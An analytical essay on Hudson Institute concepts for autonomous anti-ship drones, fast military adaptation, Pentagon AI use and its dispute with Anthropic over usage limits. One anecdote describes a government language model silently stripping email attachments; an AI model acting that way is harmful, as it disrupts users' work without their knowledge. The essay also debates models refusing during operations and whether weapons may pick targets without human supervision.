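Suppose a squadron with ten trucks is hiding on Okinawa or on Luzon in the Philippines. Each truck carries five drones similar to the Shahed-136, the one-way attack drone that Russia fires at Ukraine. The crews move often, set out decoys and give off few signals.

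A satellite or stealthy aircraft finds the invasion fleet and passes its position to the squadron. This step needs a data link. Each drone then gets a "kill box," an area where it may search for and attack ships, and the crews launch the drones. Squadrons would usually launch together. Three could send 150 drones at once, or a mixture of armed drones, decoys and jammers.

People choose the box and when to launch, and the drones fly there by themselves. On the way they scan with cheap cameras and radio receivers, share what they find over short-range links, and steer around threats. If a longer-range link is working, they can receive new target positions. Inside the box, each drone picks a ship and attacks it on its own.

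The drone needs this freedom because it is slow. At 100 knots, it takes four hours to fly 400 nautical miles. By then, a ship moving at 15 knots could be 60 nautical miles from where the satellite saw it, and the drone would have to search for it unless someone sent a new position.

A link lets a person or a large computer elsewhere study the pictures, but China will try to jam it, and the jamming is likely to be strongest near the fleet. Software on the drone doesn't need the link, but it has to work with the sensors and processor that fit inside a $125,000 weapon. Better ones would make the drone more expensive, and the plan relies on having many drones. Sharing data between nearby drones is a reasonable compromise, although they still have to recognize the right ships on their own.

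That may be difficult, because China's fleet would include merchant ships and decoys, and a ferry full of soldiers looks much like any other ferry. In the simulation, China landed only 8 percent more shiploads when American forces were 50 percent worse at telling real targets from decoys. But that figure accounts for wasted weapons and not for what would happen if a drone hit a civilian ship.

Each drone carries a warhead of 100 to 200 pounds. A hit could sink a small boat but would probably only damage or disable a large ship. Walton and Patt think the drones help more by making escorts use up missiles on cheap targets. The escorts may then have to leave to reload, which lets more of the bombers' missiles get through.

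### Limits, and the case for crews

The center itself credits crewed forces with most of the Chinese ships sunk. In the simulation, the Air Force made 57 to 69 percent of the ship kills, and bombers accounted for more than three-quarters of those on average. Walton and Patt report that the United States lost when they cut the Core Force considerably to pay for the other parts. Bombers need the Core Force's tankers, and without its fighters, Chinese aircraft could hunt down the trucks. Clark writes that the hellscape "cannot stop an invasion alone," and that uncrewed vessels can't do peacetime jobs such as search and rescue.

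Cheap weapons also run out. In the simulation, the very long-range missile squadrons used up their missiles after an average of 36 hours, and the counter-air drones lasted 54 hours. Walton and Patt did not model resupply. Russia and Ukraine have shown that factories can make thousands of attack drones a month, but American drones would have to be carried across the Pacific during a war because their range of 300 to 1,500 nautical miles is too short to fly it.

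The plan's balanced force would need nearly 11,000 more personnel overall than the Air Force had in 2025, partly to repair and defend the airfields.

Researchers outside Hudson have reached similar conclusions about what Taiwan should buy. A study by the Center for a New American Security called for Taiwan to acquire large numbers of affordable drones that can work when the enemy is trying to disrupt communications, and to build up its own factories, Taipei Times (2026) reported. Drones made in Taiwan would have an advantage over an American force because they would not have to cross the Pacific. When a US Navy captain described plans for thousands of uncrewed vessels in the Indo-Pacific by 2030, Taiwanese analysts welcomed the plan but doubted that it would help Taiwan much directly, given American problems with production, logistics and surveillance, according to OODA Loop's *Could thousands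 of US ‘hellscape’ drone boats mess with PLA plans*.

### What the Pentagon has taken up

The clearest evidence of the center's influence comes from the US Navy, whose summary of its Hedge Strategy includes a diagram of likely and unlikely conflicts credited as "Derived from Clark and Patt." The Navy also uses their reasoning that the main fleet can handle most challenges, but designing it for every possible one would cost too much.

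The Navy has adopted a looser version of the idea, though. Its "tailored forces" can include ordinary warships as well as uncrewed systems, and the strategy is not meant for one specific crisis, according to the summary. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, goes further and counts the Navy SEALs and the country's ballistic missiles as hedge forces, according to The Watch, a military magazine. If the term covers those, the Navy can say it has hedge forces without building the uncrewed, forward-based ones that Clark wants.

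Hudson's 2020 fleet had a documented role as well, as one of three designs that informed a Pentagon plan for the future Navy.

Hudson Institute has likened hedge forces to those the Pentagon was pursuing through its Replicator drone program, but the resemblance is the only link. The Pentagon announced Replicator in August 2023, seven months before the hedge force report came out.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. That is about twice what Walton and Patt's Edge Force would cost over a decade, although the Edge Force would serve only the Air Force. Money now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024, but it's still unclear whether the Pentagon will buy weapons suited to Taiwan or base them close enough to use.

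The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. It could help with buying drones and training people to use them. But it would group forces by technology, whereas Clark and Patt would group them by the problem they have to solve, putting submarines, corvettes and drone boats in the same force if the job calls for all three.

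## What do Clark and Patt say AI can do for a military, and who should limit it?

In 2020 Clark and Patt wanted software to help commanders regroup their forces during a battle. Their newest work is mostly about the time between battles. In *The Quick and the Dead* (March 2026), Clark, Crone and Patt argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with more firepower and better equipment. They call their method Adaptation in Contact, and it works as a loop:

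1. Units meet the enemy and record what happens, while intelligence services collect technical data on the enemy's equipment.
2. Engineers and operators use the data to change tactics, software, equipment or kill chains, which are the steps from finding a target to hitting it.
3. They check the changes and send the ones that work to the rest of the force before the enemy can react.

The enemy then responds, and the loop starts again. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an April 2026 episode of the electronic-warfare podcast From the Crow's Nest, Clark explained why no weapon gives an advantage for long. Armed forces everywhere can now get digital sensors, satellite communications and software-defined radios. Clark doesn't expect a new "wonder weapon" to change that.

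His American example is the fight with the Houthis, the Yemeni group that attacked ships in the Red Sea. The United States used up many expensive missiles at first, then learned to rely more on jamming, guns and cheaper defenses. Clark thinks American forces should seek out such lessons instead of waiting to learn them under attack.

The idea draws on an earlier Hudson report, *Software Defines Tactics*, in which Jason Weiss and Patt treated the ability to change software quickly as a military advantage. DARPA, which sponsored the 2020 study, also worked with the center on the new project.

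### Ukraine's sea drones

Clark and his colleagues see an early version of the loop in Ukraine's Black Sea campaign. Teams of operators and engineers kept changing their drone boats' hulls, payloads and autonomy, using data from each attack. Clark and his colleagues argue that this let a small force keep Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroy ships inside defended ports.

In one turn of the loop, a boat might lose its radio link a mile from the harbor, and the recording would show which frequencies the Russians jammed. Engineers would add a second radio and let the boat steer itself over the last mile. The next boats would carry both changes, so the Russians would need a different defense.

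The campaign is good evidence that a country with hardly any navy can badly damage a large one, but weaker evidence that Ukraine succeeded because it adapted quickly. Ukraine also sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, with missiles fired from shore, and cheap drone boats would have been a problem for Russia even if their design had never changed. Ryan (2025), who interviewed senior Ukrainian officers, points out that both sides are adapting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online at once, which makes the whole contest hard to understand.

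The theory fits the land war less well. Clark says Ukraine held off a much larger army by adapting faster, but that Russia has since learned to keep up, which partly explains the stalemate. He now expects wars to be long and to end without a clear military result, and thinks a war over Taiwan could go the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the report's claim that faster adaptation can "decisively defeat" a stronger force. Clark and colleagues also say that whoever first builds the right infrastructure could gain a "potentially insurmountable advantage," but they stress that the technology for it is available worldwide. If so, a rival could copy the infrastructure, as Russia has copied some of Ukraine's habits.

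### What speed is worth

Clark and colleagues say they demonstrate their main claim analytically, but the executive summary does not include any of the model's assumptions or results. A made-up example shows what such a result would depend on.

Suppose two sides attack each other with drones. The fast side needs two weeks to respond to any change by the enemy, and the slow side needs six. A drone hits its target 60 percent of the time while the enemy has no answer to it, and 20 percent of the time once the enemy has one. The fast side's drones are then ahead for six weeks in every eight, and the slow side's for two:

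- Fast side: (6 × 60% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 8 = 50% of drones hit.
- Slow side: (2 × 60% + 6 × 20%) ÷ 8 = 30% of drones hit.

With equal numbers of drones, the fast side gets five hits for every three by the slow side. The slow side can cancel that advantage by sending two-thirds more drones or by learning to respond in two weeks.

So a great deal depends on production. At Hudson's June 2026 event, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, Sam Lisbonne of the drone-boat maker Saronic said that Ukraine had taught lessons about adaptation and mass. The two conflict because building at scale usually means building the same thing over and over. Saronic tries to achieve both by keeping the hull the same and changing the sensors, payloads and software.

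CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* sides with the center, arguing that mass helps but works efficiently only for an army that adapts from the bottom up. That seems right for drones that the enemy has learned to jam, since sending more mostly wastes them. But software can't replace missiles that have been fired. Some squadrons in Walton and Patt's simulation ran out within days, and the long wars that Clark expects would make factories even more important.

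### The same bottlenecks

In Adaptation in Contact, Clark and colleagues argue that an organization gains a more lasting advantage by continually producing changes than by making a brilliant decision. They say such a decision helps the unit that makes it, but an enemy countermeasure can undo it at once. Their approach differs from decision-centric warfare, which relies on faster decisions in combat.

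Clark and Patt still see value in planning software, but they say the Pentagon needs infrastructure that can exploit the options it finds. Without that, they say, AI only speeds up thinking "inside the same bottlenecks." For example, a tool like those in the Air Force's DASH experiments, which produced plans in seconds, might propose a plan that needs jammers to imitate a new Chinese radar. If officials take six months to approve the jammers' new software, the commander can't use the plan.

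Two stories from the June event support the warning. Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin described producing 628,000 lines of code in a week with an AI coding tool, though the company was not using that tool on government contracts. Someone still has to test that much code, and Clark says new ideas will go unused if testing doesn't speed up too. In the second story, the AI itself was the bottleneck. Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless companies, said a government office had installed a language model to comply with cybersecurity rules, and the model then removed the attachments from emails the office sent him without the senders noticing.

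Clark and colleagues name three institutional barriers. Clark explained them and his remedies on the podcast:

| Barrier | Why it slows change | What Clark would do |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between those who fight and those who equip them | Officials write requirements years ahead | Start from a problem that forces have today and compare solutions that already exist |
| The wall between military operations and intelligence | Intelligence goes through a slow, deliberate transfer before the military can use it | Send signals from the battlefield straight to developers, with software removing details that would reveal the source |
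| Budgets based on predicted needs | The Pentagon prepares a budget about three years before it takes effect | Let managers move money between programs without returning to Congress |

Clark says the Pentagon's buying rules exist to prevent fraud, waste and the purchase of the wrong system, and that they suited the Cold War, when weapons took 20 years to build anyway. The wall around intelligence work was meant to keep the military from taking it over. Clark thinks it is too late to worry about that, but he doesn't say what would replace the protection.

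To get past the barriers, Clark and colleagues want "digital rails," named after the railroads that Prussia used to gather its armies faster than its opponents in the nineteenth century. The rails include data pipelines from the battlefield to engineers, simulations for testing changes, and secure channels that deliver approved updates to units within hours. The report recommends separate loops, each running at a speed that suits its mission, so that the slowest doesn't hold up the rest. A jammer might get new software every week and a submarine once a year.

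The Pentagon is already working on parts of this. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial of AI for handling classification, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes software guidance that took effect in September. Clark praised the Pentagon's reforms in a Defense One column, "The Pentagon chooses learning over losing."

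He also thinks forces designed for one region may need companies to own and run some of the equipment, because it would change too often for normal training and repair. That would suit the defense technology firms with ties to the center.

### Testing in a hurry

The simulations are probably the weakest of the rails. Venditti described an investigation into a fault during fighting in the Red Sea. A government organization used its own simulation to explain the fault, the two developers used theirs, and an independent auditor and the regional command each reached a different conclusion. Experts who can't agree on why a system failed will struggle to predict how a new version will perform. Clark's partial solution is to put instruments on deployed units and treat their operations as part of the test program.

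Testing less would make each change quicker but may not produce working changes any sooner. If the fast side in the drone example skips tests to cut its two weeks to one, half of its changes might then fail. It would then need two attempts on average, so a working change would still take two weeks. Besides losing time, the side could lose its boats if it sent a faulty update to all of them.

*Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, describes the same dilemma: an army that must adapt in an emergency risks either fielding unproven systems or letting the enemy set the pace. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) recommends that military leaders define in advance which failures they will accept. David Byrd, a fellow at the center, suggested a practical version of this at the June event. He wouldn't want a missile designed hastily with AI on a destroyer, but he might try it on an uncrewed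 speedboat. This is sensible when only the boat is at risk, but it doesn't protect anyone the missile might hit by mistake.

Clark and colleagues would also run the loop in peacetime. American forces would make "calibrated moves," watch how China reacts and learn which moves make it uncertain. Clark would sometimes mislead China by showing it behavior or equipment that the United States wouldn't use in a war. China can do the same, so its reactions may be poor data. A move meant as an experiment could also look like preparation for an attack. The 2020 study acknowledged the same danger in its own concept.

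### Emil Michael on staff chatbots and targeting

Patt interviewed Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, at the same event. Patt was moderating, so his questions don't show what he believes, and Michael's answers give the department's view.

Michael said that 80,000 of the department's 3.5 million people were using its AI tools in December 2025. Six months after it put Google's Gemini on its unclassified networks, 1.5 million were using AI every day. They use it, for example, to write job descriptions or to draft a report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. When Patt asked about models making things up, Michael pointed to written policies and training, and compared the risks to those of a web browser. But about 50,000 people had taken the hour-long training course, or one for every 30 daily users. The browser comparison is also weak, because a browser shows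 a page that someone else wrote, while a language model can put an invented fact into the report itself.

Michael said that specialists draw up target lists without AI. The software helps decide when to strike, based on the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. This doesn't strictly contradict Foreign Policy's account that American forces used AI to prioritize targets in Iran, because ranking a list is different from writing one. But timing can matter as much as the choice of target, since an office full of people at noon may be empty at midnight.

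A reporter from Responsible Statecraft asked how the department protected civilians, given reports that the military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, about a thousand times on the first day of the war. Michael said he couldn't discuss how the department was using AI, and then talked about paperwork and supply lines. He insisted that AI was taking over "human drudgery" and not judgment. But he also said the department would use AI "much differently" in a major conflict over Taiwan and could accept much more risk. So the restraint he described is a choice for present conditions, and it might not last into a war over Taiwan, the conflict the center mostly writes about.

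### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Patt summarized the common understanding of the dispute, which was that the company was happy to work with the Pentagon, but not on domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and end its contracts. Patt said the company's request would sound reasonable to the average American, and asked for the Pentagon's side.

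Michael replied that the department doesn't conduct domestic surveillance and that the law already forbids it. If AI made some new kind of surveillance possible, Congress should decide what to do about it. On weapons, he said he had given Anthropic's leaders three examples:

- A laser uses AI to shoot down a swarm of drones attacking a base. By his account, they accepted this.
- A minesweeper finds and blows up a mine by itself. They accepted this too.
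- An interceptor in space automatically destroys a Chinese hypersonic missile ten minutes before it hits an American city. They weren't sure.

Michael concluded that nobody could list every case in advance, and that a private company shouldn't approve them one at a time. The examples show that a ban on all autonomous weapons would be too broad. But in each example a machine destroys another weapon, and none covers the harder cases, in which a machine chooses to attack a vehicle, a ship or a person.

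Michael's argument from democracy is only partly convincing. It makes sense for elected officials to set the rules, because voters can replace them but not a company's managers. But a supplier that refuses a job doesn't overrule Congress, because the department can hire someone else. Michael said it had already moved two-thirds or more of the work to other providers and would always keep two or three. His argument about reliability is stronger, because a commander needs to know before an operation what the software will refuse to do. He said that Anthropic had expressed unease about the possible use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and he feared that a safeguard inside a model might stop it working in the middle of an operation.

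### Who writes the rules

A week before the interview, President Trump had signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered annual reviews of the policy. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

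The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less direct. A company could put limits in a contract without being able to switch the system off. It is unclear whether a model trained to refuse certain requests would count as having the power to "prevent use."

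The rule on changes could also hinder Adaptation in Contact, in which companies might update software every few days. If the government takes weeks to approve each update, the approval process will become another bottleneck.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, welcomed the memorandum's "meaningful steps" in a statement by Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. But the privacy group EPIC said the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," which leaves open any new method that Congress hasn't yet considered.

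Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. That is a good reason to put limits into law, and Michael's argument that Congress should decide is another. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included limits in its June draft of the annual defense bill. The directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. The draft requires that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon's records show how it selected targets. It forbids letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but doesn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets. It also tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

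Such rules could be difficult to apply to Walton and Patt's anti-ship drone, which picks its own target inside its kill box. If China jams the link, nobody can supervise the drone or call it back, so a strict reading of the Senate draft would rule it out in the waters it is meant for. A looser reading might accept limits that people set before launch, such as the boundaries of the search area and a time when the search must end.

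The design is better evidence of Patt's position than any of his questions to Michael. He is willing to let a weapon choose its own target once a person has decided where and when it may search. This goes further than the 2020 concept of "human command and machine control", in which the commander chose among the software's plans.

Clark also told From the Crow's Nest that there should be a "bright line" between commercial technology and its military versions, so that no civilian worker helps with a military operation without knowing it. He said that involving civilians unknowingly would be unethical and could make them combatants whom an enemy might attack. Yet the digital rails would use commercial technology, and Clark accepts that an enemy would then see civilian data centers as targets, much as the Confederacy saw the Union's railroads. Separating the software wouldn't protect people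 who work in or near a data center that serves both civilian and military users.

The Senate draft would also have the Pentagon's test office check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposals in Adaptation in Contact would give the office far more work, because a weapon's software might change within weeks of passing its tests.
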